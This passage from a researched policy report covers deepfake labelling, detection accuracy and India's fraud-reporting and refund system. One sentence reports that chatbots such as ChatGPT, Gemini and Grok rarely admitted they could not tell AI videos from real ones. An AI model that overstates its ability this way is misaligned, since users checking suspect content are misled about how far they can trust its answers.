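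These cases are slow. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024, more than two and a half years before the preliminary finding. Its only fine on X under the DSA, €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, came in December 2025 after two years. X is challenging the fine in the EU's General Court, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support the company. A decision against Grok would probably meet the same opposition.

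### Congress and the state laws

Two bills would extend federal law beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right over digital copies of their voice and likeness and make platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). The most similar existing law is Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects people's voices against unauthorised AI copies. India's nearest equivalent is the personality rights developed by its courts.

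The Senate Judiciary Committee cleared the NO FAKES Act in June, although some senators had raised First Amendment concerns that they hoped to settle before a full vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. As of early December, there was no sign that either bill had become law.

Congress could also override (pre-empt) state laws. The 2025 text of the NO FAKES Act would displace many newer state laws on digital replicas, but not those on sexual and election deepfakes. Broader attempts have failed so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. For now, a company with users across the country has to follow the federal removal rule and whichever state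 laws remain in force.

### Rules, fines and narrow harms

MeitY can change a platform's duties by publishing an amendment. The EU needed a new regulation to extend its marking deadline by four months, and that took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to adoption by the Parliament and the Council. India can therefore respond to a new kind of fake much faster, but companies and users have less chance to object, and a future ministry can change the duties just as quickly.

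The sanctions also differ. European regulators can fine a platform that fails to assess its risks, but the platform keeps its protection from liability for individual posts as long as it acts on valid notices. India's penalty is the loss of that protection, which harms a platform only if someone then wins a case against it. The Indian threat is therefore more alarming but less certain, so a cautious company may remove too much, while one that expects no prosecution can ignore it.

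The American approach gives companies the clearest instructions. A platform knows what kind of image it must remove, who can request removal, how long it has to comply, and the penalty for each failure. But federal law leaves most political deepfakes and celebrity investment scams to other laws or to the platforms' own policies.

| | India | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must label | Services that offer generation tools; the largest social platforms | Toolmakers, by machine-readable mark; professional users, by visible or audible disclosure | No federal duty; some state laws, including California's |
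| What platforms must remove, and when | Unlawful content, 3 hours after a government notice or court order; nudity and impersonation, 2 hours after a victim's complaint | Illegal content, "expeditiously" after a valid notice | Intimate images shared without consent, 48 hours after a valid request |
| Who enforces | MeitY and other agencies, through notices; courts decide on liability | National authorities and the Commission | FTC for platforms; Justice Department for people who post; states for their own laws |
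| Maximum penalty | Loss of safe harbour; no fine under the IT Rules | 3% of worldwide turnover for labelling, 6% under the DSA, 7% for banned tools | $53,088 per violation for platforms; 3 years in prison for people who post |
| Satire | No exemption from labelling | Lighter disclosure if "evidently" satirical | Strong First Amendment protection |

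## Do labels, embedded metadata and detection tools work?

India, the EU and California rely on visible labels and hidden marks to identify AI-made content. Evidence, mostly from Europe and the United States, suggests that these measures help a little. In the most informative recent experiment, labels changed what viewers believed by only a few percentage points. In the larger upload tests, platforms labelled between a third and two-thirds of the AI material, and neither people nor software can reliably find the rest.

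### What a label does to a viewer

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed news posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU and asked them whether each claim was true. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made picture. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI pictures, and one saw labels that were sometimes wrong or missing.

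Lawmakers mostly worry about false claims accompanied by AI pictures, and labels helped people reject these slightly more often. Participants rejected 84.9% of the claims when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.

The labels also made people less likely to believe true claims that came with an AI picture, and more likely to believe false claims that came with a human-made one. People seem to have taken the label as a judgement of the claim, although it only describes how the picture was made. Overall, the groups with labels were worse at telling true claims from false ones than the group without, but the difference was tiny and only just statistically significant, which is too weak to conclude that labels make people more gullible. The labels did shift some mistakes from labelled posts to unlabelled ones.

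*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) notes that labelling AI-made content can make misleading fakes without a label more credible. Psychologists had already found a similar "implied truth effect" with fact-checking warnings. When some posts carry a warning, people assume that the others have passed a check. If this holds in India, fraudsters who avoid labels will benefit more as labels become more common.

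About three-quarters of participants who had seen labels in the experiment said they would like them on real platforms, but many didn't trust them. Even in the group whose labels were all correct, 67% thought they had seen an AI picture without a label, and 49% thought they had seen a label on a human-made one.

A deepfake can also do damage after viewers know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, who each watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. The video influenced even participants who had first read a warning that it was fake. The samples were small, but the results suggest that a label on a fabricated confession would not fully protect the person it depicts.

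Experiments with text, which India's rules don't cover, have had similar results. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes a test in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message on a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI model wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three cases. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes a nationally representative British survey in which an AI label made a text seem less accurate but did not significantly change support for the policy it described.

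It is less clear whether labels stop people sharing. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment with ten label designs, none of which changed how much people engaged with a post, while Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which engagement fell. If labels do reduce engagement, creators can keep more of their audience by lying about their use of AI. That would be a problem for India, where large platforms must first ask uploaders whether their content is AI-generated.

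There seems to be no comparable experiment with Indian participants. The Americans and Europeans who judged the news posts were fluent in English and had each completed more than 50 online surveys. Someone in rural Odisha using their first smartphone may not notice a small English label or know what it means. The Indian rules don't specify the label's wording.

### Counting the labels

In most upload tests, the testers make pictures or videos with well-known AI tools, post them without declaring that they are synthetic, and count the labels that appear. The tools usually leave a hidden mark in the file, such as a signed C2PA record (also called Content Credentials), so the platform only has to read that mark.

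In October 2025, journalists posted a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video tool, on eight platforms. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), only YouTube told viewers that the clip was synthetic, and only in a description they had to open. All eight platforms removed the video's Content Credentials.

Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a much larger test that month with 516 posts on five platforms. It found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label material made with their own AI tools, and that TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved.

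IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, found why so many labels were missing. Meta's image tool wrote its AI tag in one format, while Google's and OpenAI's tools used a C2PA record. Instagram seemed to read only the first format and LinkedIn only the second. Pinterest read both, but could not interpret the version of C2PA that Google used. This supports WITNESS's complaint that India's rules let every company choose its own format. It also shows that naming C2PA in the rules would not be enough, because a platform can treat two companies' files differently even when both follow the standard.

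Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the most recent test, in September 2026. They asked ten AI tools for a realistic picture or video of a person walking down a street, posted the 17 resulting files from an empty account on four platforms, and checked for labels a day later. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 uploads, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Few of the failures were due to missing marks, since 15 of the 17 files carried one that free tools could detect. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of OpenAI's files, although those files carried several kinds of mark.

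| Test | What the testers posted | What the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 pictures and videos on 5 platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files on 4 platforms, 59 uploads | 36 (61%) |

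The tests used different tools and platforms, so the rise from 33% to 61% is only a rough measure of progress. Instagram probably did improve, going from worst in March to best in September, when it labelled every file from Google and OpenAI, presumably because it had started to read C2PA records.

These tests were also easy, because nobody tried to hide anything. To see what happens with ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 of them and examined 500 by hand. Among those they found by searching for subjects such as wars, floods and Donald Trump, they identified 43 deepfakes, and the platforms had labelled 14 of them. Labels were much more common on posts found through keywords such as "madewithai", whose creators mostly weren't trying to fool anyone. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

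Only 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description, one or two taps away. India's "easily noticeable" standard would be hard to meet with labels placed there.

### What happens to the hidden mark

Metadata is text stored in the same file as the picture. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and a platform that compresses an upload often discards it. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels, so it can survive screenshots and compression. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, the metadata was mostly gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect their own companies' watermarks. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file.

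Much of the video shared in India travels through WhatsApp. Someone who saves a labelled Instagram reel and forwards it there will probably send it without the label or metadata. India's ban on removing metadata may not cover a platform that only hosts the video.

### No Indian audit

Nobody appears to have run an upload test in India since the labelling rules took effect on 20 February 2026. The closest thing is The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026). Its fact-checkers searched by keyword for AI-made election videos from Assam, West Bengal, Kerala and Tamil Nadu, and found about 19 that had circulated between January and April. None had a label from the uploader or the platform.

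Several of the 19 unlabelled AI videos The Quint found came from the official accounts of the BJP, the Congress and the DMK, a party in Tamil Nadu. The parties had broken the Election Commission's instructions to label such material. Some of these videos were harmless, such as a BJP reel about a burial site in Assam that had become a World Heritage Site. The Quint doesn't say how many labelled videos were circulating, so its count can't show how often platforms miss AI videos. Some of the 19 may also predate the rules.

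Officials said they would give platforms time to fit labelling tools before enforcing the rules strictly, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* (2026). Companies would have to be ready to show the government that their tools worked, but the officials did not mention showing the public. A newsroom in Delhi could check the tools independently in a few days by repeating Rijsbosch and colleagues' test, which needed 17 files and an empty account on each platform. It could run the test in Hindi and Tamil as well as English.

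### Can people tell?

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) describes a website that shows visitors 20 pictures and asks which are real. Its introduction cites recent studies of images, text and audio in which people did only slightly better than guessing. Warning people doesn't solve this. In an older experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, a warning did not help viewers see the flaws in a fake video themselves, so they had to decide whether to trust whoever issued the warning.

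Even people who regularly work with AI content can have trouble identifying it. The three researchers who examined the 500 posts for Rijsbosch and colleagues had that experience and no time limit. They classed 14 posts as unclear, and five posts they had judged unclear or genuine carried a platform's AI label.

Voices matter more for phone fraud. In a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time, and recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. The listeners didn't know the speakers, and a friend might do better. But the imitation of a colleague's voice convinced P. S. Radhakrishnan, who had known that colleague for forty years.

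### Can software tell?

A detector is usually a program trained on many real and fake examples to recognise traces that AI tools leave, such as odd skin textures or unnatural regularities in speech. It works well on fakes like those it was trained on, but worse on fakes from newer tools, which leave different traces, and on files that have been compressed, cropped or recorded off a screen.

Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test published in 2025, used fakes that had circulated on social media instead of ones made in a laboratory. Open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on it than on earlier tests, depending on whether they judged images, sound or video. Both detectors and fakes have improved since. WITNESS tested detection tools with its own benchmark, TRIED, and reports that they performed inconsistently across file types and contexts, missing significant numbers of fakes and raising significant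 numbers of false alarms.

AI companies also offer checkers for their own products. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one. Many people will ask a chatbot instead, which may be worse. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ChatGPT failed to spot 92% of Sora videos without a watermark, although OpenAI makes both products. When the watermark was visible, ChatGPT still missed 7.5% and Grok missed 30%. The chatbots rarely told users that they couldn't do the job. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%.

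A detector can also mislead people when it correctly identifies the use of AI. *India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next* (Alimardani, Castellanos and Santos, 2026) describes a case from December 2025, when someone used AI to sharpen a blurry image of a protester facing security forces in Tehran. Fact-checkers confirmed from several angles that the scene was real, but the Iranian government pointed to the traces of AI and called it a fabrication. A record of what the editor had changed would have made that claim harder to make.

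Alimardani and colleagues, who work for WITNESS, say that India is the first country to make platforms' legal protection depend on whether their detectors work. That probably overstates the rules, since a platform that honestly misses a fake should keep its protection. They argue more convincingly that the incentives are lopsided, because a platform takes a legal risk by leaving up a fake but faces no consequence for removing a genuine video. YouTube partly addresses this by letting creators remove labels based only on its own detection system, which it began using in May 2026, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

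Indian phone calls are harder still for detectors. Ordinary phone lines discard the higher frequencies of speech, and internet calls compress the sound, so some of the traces a detector relies on are lost. Compression also makes real voices sound slightly artificial. A detector trained mainly on clear English recordings may therefore miss a cloned Bhojpuri voice, or flag a real one because the accent is unfamiliar. Buyers in India should ask for error rates on phone audio in each language, because a single overall figure could hide a failure in one of them.

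### India's own detectors

The government is paying for Indian tools under the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme. In July 2026 Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the Lok Sabha that it had approved 13 projects, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026). He named three that deal with deepfakes:

- **Saakshya** comes from two of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), in Jodhpur and Madras. It is a "multi-agent" system, which generally means that several AI programs share the work, for example by examining different parts of the evidence.
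- **AI Vishleshak** aims to improve the detection of forged audio and video. Its developers, at IIT Mandi and the Himachal Pradesh forensic service, also want it to detect forged signatures and to explain its results.
- **IIT Kharagpur's voice project** is meant to detect cloned voices in real time, so it is the most relevant of the three to phone fraud.

IANS's account of the minister's reply gives no error rates for any of the tools. It says the government had held 6,650 cyber security workshops, attended by more than 11.37 lakh (1.1 million) people. A useful test of a detector would measure how many fakes it catches and how many genuine recordings it wrongly flags, on material its developers did not choose.

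Saakshya or AI Vishleshak could help an investigator who has a recording, several days to study it, and bank and phone records to check the result against. The Kharagpur system would have to produce a result while the victim is still talking.

### A million calls

Suppose a phone company screens a million calls, 100 of which use a cloned voice, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. A 1% false-alarm rate would be good for a detector working on compressed phone audio.

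If a company screens a million calls, 100 of them fake, with a detector that catches 90 of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine calls, it will send out 10,089 warnings. Of these, 9,999 will be false, so fewer than one warning in a hundred will be right. A customer who has had several false warnings about calls from relatives will probably ignore the next one.

This happens because genuine calls vastly outnumber fakes. If *p* is the share of calls that are fake, *c* the share of fakes the detector catches and *f* the share of genuine calls it wrongly flags, the share of warnings that are right is

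*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. A detector that caught all 100 fakes would barely help, because 99% of its warnings would still be wrong. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

| Genuine calls wrongly flagged | False alarms | Fakes caught | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

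The company could also check only calls during which the customer starts a large transfer to a new account. Suppose one in 100 of these calls involves a cloned voice. Out of 10,000 such calls, the original detector would catch 90 fakes and raise 99 false alarms, so nearly half its warnings would be right. Even a mediocre detector becomes useful when something other than the voice has already raised suspicion. But the phone company, the bank and the app carrying the call would have to share information within seconds.

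### When the fake is a live call

Labels and metadata do almost nothing against a fraudster on a live call, because the call never passes through an upload check. WhatsApp encrypts calls, so a detector would have to run on the victim's phone. In Radhakrishnan's case, it would have had to judge a compressed call with a Telugu-accented voice and only half a minute of video.

Detection tools also fail when a scam uses no AI, as can happen in a digital arrest. A correct result of "no sign of AI" could even make things worse, because a frightened victim might take it as proof that the caller was a real officer. The implied truth effect suggests the same danger, although experiments so far have tested posts, not calls.

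Calling the friend's saved number, as Radhakrishnan eventually did, would work against even a perfect clone, because it doesn't depend on how the caller looks or sounds. The call is free and takes a minute, but the victim has to think of it before paying and be able to make it. Victims of a digital arrest usually can't, so someone else has to interrupt the scam, such as a bank that delays the transfer.

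## What happens when a victim of impersonation fraud reports it?

A victim who has already paid needs the banks to stop the money before the gang withdraws it. I4C runs a national system for this in India, and it can act within minutes. Returning the money takes much longer, because the police have to approve the refund and, for larger sums, a court has to order it. The procedure is the same whether the caller used a cloned voice, a deepfake or only a uniform.

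### From the call to the hold

The victim calls 1930, the national helpline, or fills in a form on the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal. The operator, who usually works for the state police, takes down the victim's bank, the account that received the money, and the time, amount and reference number of each payment. The victim gets an acknowledgement number and needs it later to claim a refund.

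These details go into the Citizen Financial Cyber Fraud Reporting and Management System, a platform that connects police forces with banks and payment companies. The alert then passes from bank to bank:

1. The platform alerts the victim's bank and the bank that received the money.
2. The receiving bank looks for the money in the account. If any is left, the bank places a hold on it, so that the account holder can't withdraw or transfer it.
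3. If the account holder has already sent some of it on, the bank records where it went, and the platform alerts the next bank.
4. The next bank repeats these steps. The search ends when banks have held the whole sum or the rest has left the banking system, for example as cash.

Investigators call each step in this chain a layer, so the account that the victim paid into is in the first layer.

The first hour matters because Indian banks move money between accounts in seconds, at any time of day. Suppose a victim pays Rs 10 lakh (1 million rupees) into a mule account. The gang splits it between five accounts, then splits each share five ways twice more, leaving Rs 8,000 in each of 125 accounts. Before the first split, one bank could have saved all the money by acting on one account, but afterwards dozens of banks may have to act, and each mule can empty an account in one visit to a cash machine.

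Victims of a digital arrest can rarely report within an hour because they are cut off from everyone but the callers. Some pay in instalments over a week or more, and by the time they realise they have been defrauded, the first payments are gone. A late report is still worth making, since banks can hold whatever money is left.

To save time, I4C has brought staff from banks, payment companies, phone companies and the police together in one Cyber Fraud Mitigation Centre, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' reply to a question in Parliament, *Combating Digital Arrest, Blackmail, and Cyber Impersonation of Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025).

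### S. P. Oswal's Rs 7 crore

In late August 2024, callers posing as CBI officers told S. P. Oswal, the 82-year-old chairman of the textile company Vardhman Group, that his name had come up in a money-laundering case. They watched him over Skype, sent him a forged Supreme Court order and staged an online hearing before a man posing as the Chief Justice of India. Oswal said he couldn't see the man's face but heard him speak and bang a gavel. He paid Rs 7 crore (then about $830,000).

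The police in Ludhiana, Punjab, registered a case on 31 August. Banks froze about Rs 5.25 crore of the money in three accounts, and police arrested two men in Assam. Oswal got the frozen money back, which was three-quarters of his loss. The other Rs 1.75 crore had already moved through other mule accounts. The Enforcement Directorate, the central agency that investigates money laundering, was still making arrests over it in December 2025.

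I4C described this as the largest recovery in such a case up to then. Oswal hadn't reported within the first hour, but luckily the gang had left most of the money in a few accounts. He was also one of Punjab's best-known businessmen, and it is hard to know whether the police would have moved as fast for an unknown pensioner.

### From complaint to investigation

A report to the 1930 helpline can trigger a hold on the money, but it doesn't open a criminal investigation. For that, the state police must register a first information report (FIR), and many complaints never lead to one. A police station must register an FIR for a serious offence even if it happened elsewhere. This is called a "zero FIR" because the station numbers it zero before passing it to the station with jurisdiction.

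The e-Zero FIR system, which I4C began in Delhi in May 2025 for losses above Rs 10 lakh, automates the registration of an FIR. When a victim reports such a loss by phone or on the portal, the system generates an FIR and sends it to the police station responsible. The victim then has three days to sign it there, after which it becomes an ordinary FIR. By August 2026 the system was running in 19 states, according to *From RBI SOPs to a Call "Kill Switch"* (2026), an account of a Supreme Court order by the legal publisher SCC Online. The system saves victims from having to persuade a reluctant officer to write down the complaint, but it doesn't ensure that the officer investigates it well.

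The investigating officer traces the money again, this time to identify the people involved. He asks banks for account-opening documents and ATM footage, and phone companies for call records. If the mules live in five states, he needs help from five police forces, each of which may be investigating the same gang without knowing that the others are.

To address this problem, I4C built Samanvaya, a shared database that compares complaints from different states and finds the suspects, accounts or phone numbers they have in common. It is meant to find connections like the one Goa's police made between the account in the Quepem fraud and cases in other states. One of its modules, Pratibimb, maps suspects and their equipment so that officers can see which are in their own district. The Ministry of Home Affairs told Parliament in March 2025 that the system had led to 6,046 arrests and 17,185 links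 between cases, and that police had used it to send 36,296 requests for help.

The ministry didn't say how many of those arrests ended in convictions. Pratibimb works best on phones inside India, so it probably finds more mules, SIM sellers and small domestic gangs than organisers. I4C has also set up seven joint teams covering centres of phone fraud such as Jamtara in the east and Mewat near Delhi, where a suspect can cross a state border in minutes.

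### Callers in Cambodia and Myanmar

In the first four months of 2024, I4C traced about 46% of reported cyber-fraud losses to Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. Gangs there run guarded compounds where hundreds of people make calls and send messages in shifts. Some callers chose the work. Others answered advertisements for office jobs, often in Thailand, and found that the gang had taken their passports and would beat them if they refused to defraud people. Many fly to Bangkok and cross into Myanmar over the border river near the Thai town of Mae Sot.

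Indian police have no power to raid these compounds. The CBI is India's contact point for Interpol, and state police can now send requests through a portal called Bharatpol, but raids depend on the governments and armed groups that control the territory. In March 2025, after a crackdown on compounds in Myanmar, India flew 549 of its citizens home from Mae Sot. In July 2025, Cambodian police said they had arrested more than 3,000 people, including 105 Indians, in about two weeks of raids.

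People who come home from the compounds may be trafficking victims, witnesses and offenders at once. Their accounts help the CBI and state police find the Indian recruiters who sent them, and police have arrested some recruiters. The compounds' owners are harder to reach and can open another compound across a border. Fraud victims in India rarely get money back from a raid abroad, because the gang has usually moved it out of the Indian banking system long before.

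### Finding the maker of a deepfake

If nobody paid money, police investigating an online deepfake have no bank trail to follow, but they can try to trace the account that first posted it. Delhi's police opened the Rashmika Mandanna deepfake case on 10 November 2023. The video had already spread widely, and they examined more than 500 social media accounts to find the original one. On 20 January 2024, they arrested a 24-year-old digital marketer in Andhra Pradesh.

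According to the police, he ran a fan page for Mandanna and made the video to attract followers, which increased their number from about 90,000 to 108,000 in two weeks. When the outcry began, he deleted the posts and changed the page's name. Police recovered the deleted material from his devices. It's unclear whether the case has gone to trial, and there was no sign of a verdict by early December 2026.

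Police in Assam moved much faster in July 2025, arresting a mechanical engineer about a day after a woman's family complained. He had used her photographs and AI tools to create a fictitious Instagram star called Babydoll Archi, with 1.4 million followers, and sold subscriptions to erotic images with her face. Police said he was a former boyfriend and had earned about Rs 10 lakh. They were able to trace him through Instagram's records because the account was still active and in his control. The Kozhikode police, who were slowed by a SIM card registered in someone else's name, took four months.

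### Getting the money back

Until 2026, a victim whose money was frozen in a mule account usually had to ask a magistrate, often in another state, to release it. On 2 January 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs approved a standard operating procedure for holds, refunds and complaints about holds. Victims can now apply online for the return of their money through the Money Restoration Module.

The module helps only victims who reported through 1930 or the portal, and only if a bank has actually held the money, according to the Free Press Journal's *Relief for cyber scam victims*. MUCB's *Cyber Fraud Victim User Manual*, a bank's guide for customers, shows what happens next:

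1. The bank works out whose money it is holding. If it can't tell, because several victims' payments have mixed in one account, the victims share what is left in proportion.
2. The victim applies with the acknowledgement number.
3. The investigating officer checks the claim and takes an indemnity bond, a promise to repay the money if the claim turns out to be wrong. For sums above Rs 50,000 there must also be an FIR and a court order.
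4. The officer sends the bank a notice, and the bank pays.

Suppose three people lost Rs 1 lakh, Rs 1 lakh and Rs 2 lakh to the same mule account, and the bank held only Rs 1 lakh. If the bank can't tell whose money it is, the victims get Rs 25,000, Rs 25,000 and Rs 50,000.

The Rs 50,000 limit applies to the amount held in each bank account, so a victim whose money is spread across several accounts could recover more than that without going to court, as long as no account holds more than Rs 50,000. Refunds have been small in practice, averaging about Rs 5,000. Authorities had completed 36,290 refunds by August 2026, worth Rs 18.05 crore in total, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court issues directions to curb digital arrest scams* (2026).

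How quickly victims get refunds depends on the local police. In Bhopal, the police put four sub-inspectors in charge of different parts of the city to follow up on pending cases and get eligible victims their money within seven days, according to the Free Press Journal's *Bhopal police appoint four cyber cell SIs to speed up fraud refunds*.

### Holds on the wrong accounts

The bank-to-bank search can also lead to money being blocked for people who had nothing to do with the fraud. If a mule buys a gold chain or pays a restaurant bill with stolen money, the shop or restaurant becomes the next layer in the trail. *Problem With CFCFRMS* (Kushwaha, 2026) describes an architecture firm in Kochi, Kerala, that found over Rs 13.5 lakh blocked in two of its accounts. A man in Gujarat had reported a fraud, and the cyber police in Mumbai had traced the money to the firm through nine and ten layers.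 One of the flagged payments was an advance from a genuine client, and the other was a transfer between the firm's own accounts.

The bank gave the firm an investigating officer's contact details but wouldn't share the order for the hold. The officer didn't answer calls or emails, and a freedom-of-information request went unanswered for months. Kushwaha, a lawyer, calls this a system "where everyone is a victim and nobody is accountable", since the man in Gujarat couldn't access the money either.

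Businesses that sell easily resold goods are especially exposed to account freezes. In January 2026 a gold-trading business was in the Delhi High Court (2026) seeking to undo instructions that had led its banks to freeze its accounts. Police can't simply exempt such businesses, because buying gold is a convenient way to launder stolen money, and a payment for a necklace looks the same in bank records whether the buyer is an ordinary customer or a money mule.

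The January procedure deals with this in three ways. Banks should now normally hold only the disputed sum. Before, Kushwaha writes, a disputed payment of as little as Rs 10 could freeze an account with lakhs in it. The account holder can also complain through a Grievance Redressal Module to a district police officer, usually an additional or deputy superintendent. If that officer doesn't respond within 15 days, the complaint moves up automatically, and senior officers supervise the process in each state. Finally, a bank must lift a hold after 90 days unless a court has ordered it to continue. Kushwaha reads this limit as covering only sums below Rs 50,000, which would let a larger hold last as long as the investigation.

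Kushwaha thinks the procedure is real progress but that police and banks follow it unevenly. The procedure is an administrative instruction, not a law, and banks have tended to obey badly drafted police requests without questioning them. The Kochi firm would still have to deal with police in another state, and it would still learn about the hold only when a payment failed, because nobody has to notify the account holder.

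Warning an account holder before a hold would let a real mule empty the account, but that risk ends once the hold is in place. Kushwaha proposes that banks then send a written notice within 48 hours, naming the authority behind the hold, the amount in dispute and the officer who handles complaints. This would cost banks little and would have spared the Kochi firm much of its trouble.

### The Supreme Court takes up a letter

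On 21 September 2025 an elderly couple from Ambala, in the northern state of Haryana, complained to the Supreme Court in a letter written by the wife, who was 73 (Anand, 2025, *SC cracks down on digital arrest fraud*). Men posing as officials and judges had put them under "digital arrest" from 3 to 16 September, shown them forged Supreme Court orders and taken Rs 1.055 crore.

On 17 October the Supreme Court of India opened a case itself, *In Re* (2025), without any party filing suit. In the opening order, the judges wrote that they would ordinarily have told the state police to act faster. But they were "aghast" that the fraudsters had forged orders in the Court's own name, and they knew from press reports that the couple were not the only victims. They called on the central government, the CBI and the Haryana authorities to respond.

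On 1 December 2025, the Court made the CBI the lead agency for digital arrest cases and told it to seek Interpol's help. It told every state to give the CBI the consent it needs to work there, and ordered online platforms to give investigators the data they asked for. N. S. Nappinai, the lawyer the Court had appointed to advise it, had sorted the scams into digital arrests, fake investments and fake part-time jobs. The judges decided to deal with digital arrests first.

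The same order strengthened the power to freeze accounts. High Courts had disagreed about this power, and the Bombay High Court's Nagpur bench had held that police needed a magistrate's order. Pending appeals, the Supreme Court of India allowed the CBI and state police to freeze accounts "with or without FIR" if the money in them appeared to come from a reported cybercrime. This protects the quick freezes that every refund depends on, but it also left people like the Kochi architects with less protection, a month before the grievance procedure existed.

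On 16 December 2025, the Supreme Court of India ordered the Delhi police to hand a 76-year-old widow's case to the CBI. She had told the Court that she had lost her life savings. The police had registered her FIR on 26 August, but the judges said her voice had not been heard "in the corridors of the Banks and the investigating agencies". The Court also sent Nappinai's proposals, including a scheme to compensate victims, to the ministries and regulators concerned. It told phone companies to stop issuing SIM boxes, which hold many SIM cards and can make a call from abroad appear to come from an Indian number.

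On 9 February 2026, the Supreme Court of India directed the Home Ministry to formally adopt the January procedure and issue it nationwide, and told High Courts to ensure that lower courts complied. This gave the procedure some of the authority that an administrative instruction lacks, but it took time to spread. The Meghalaya High Court issued its *Notification 28.04.2026* (2026) eleven weeks later, and Kushwaha still found compliance uneven in May.

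The Court also recorded that the CBI had set a threshold of Rs 10 crore in losses for investigating digital arrests. The threshold greatly reduces the practical effect of the December order. The Ambala couple lost about a tenth of that, and even Oswal's loss of Rs 7 crore would have fallen short. Most victims therefore still depend on their state police, unless they get the Supreme Court's attention, as the widow did.

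On 4 August 2026, the Court told all states to start using the refund and grievance modules and to move towards adopting the e-Zero FIR. Courts handling frozen accounts are to encourage people to try the grievance module first, but SCC Online notes that using it doesn't stop anyone from going to court. The next status report had to show how many grievances people had filed and how much money had been returned, by state and by bank. The CBI was to consider either lowering its threshold or adding together the losses of all the victims of one gang. Adding losses together would suit a fraud run from a compound much better than counting each victim separately.

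Victims had complained that banks took weeks or months to pay even after a court or the police had ordered a refund. *Digital arrest scams* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the Court gave banks 48 hours to pay after receiving such an order. A bank can take longer only for specific reasons, which it must give in writing to the authority that ordered the refund, but it doesn't have to tell the victim.

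The 48-hour limit covers only the final step. An officer still has to approve the claim, and a victim with more than Rs 50,000 held in one account needs an FIR and a court order. The Court set no deadline for issuing that order, and the order cannot help victims whose money was gone before a bank could hold it. Their best hope is compensation, and the Court has been pressing the RBI to make banks pay when their carelessness allowed the fraud.

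## What must banks, phone companies and messaging apps do to prevent the fraud?

Refunds usually return only part of the money, so the government and the Supreme Court have also tried to make scams harder to carry out. An impersonation scam typically needs a phone number, a messaging app account, a transfer and a mule account, and India now has some check on each. The checks on calls are the furthest along, while the strongest new duties on banks begin only in 2027. The RBI has reportedly dropped its plan for a compulsory delay on transfers.

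### Foreign calls with Indian numbers

Callers abroad can make a false Indian number appear on the victim's screen by inserting it into the call's signalling, which is known as spoofing. Phone companies can't block every foreign call that shows an Indian number, because some come from Indians travelling abroad. Since October 2024 they have used a shared system, the Centralised International Out Roamer, to identify genuine travellers, according to the Supreme Court of India's order of 9 February 2026. If the number's owner isn't roaming abroad, the phone company blocks the call.

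The Department of Telecommunications said the system stopped 1.35 crore (13.5 million) calls in its first 24 hours, and later said the daily number had fallen to a small fraction of that. The drop shows that gangs are trying to spoof numbers less often, but it doesn't necessarily mean they are defrauding fewer people, because they can call over WhatsApp instead or route calls through a SIM box in India. The government has since notified rules on who may possess radio equipment, partly to restrict these boxes.

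### The name on the SIM

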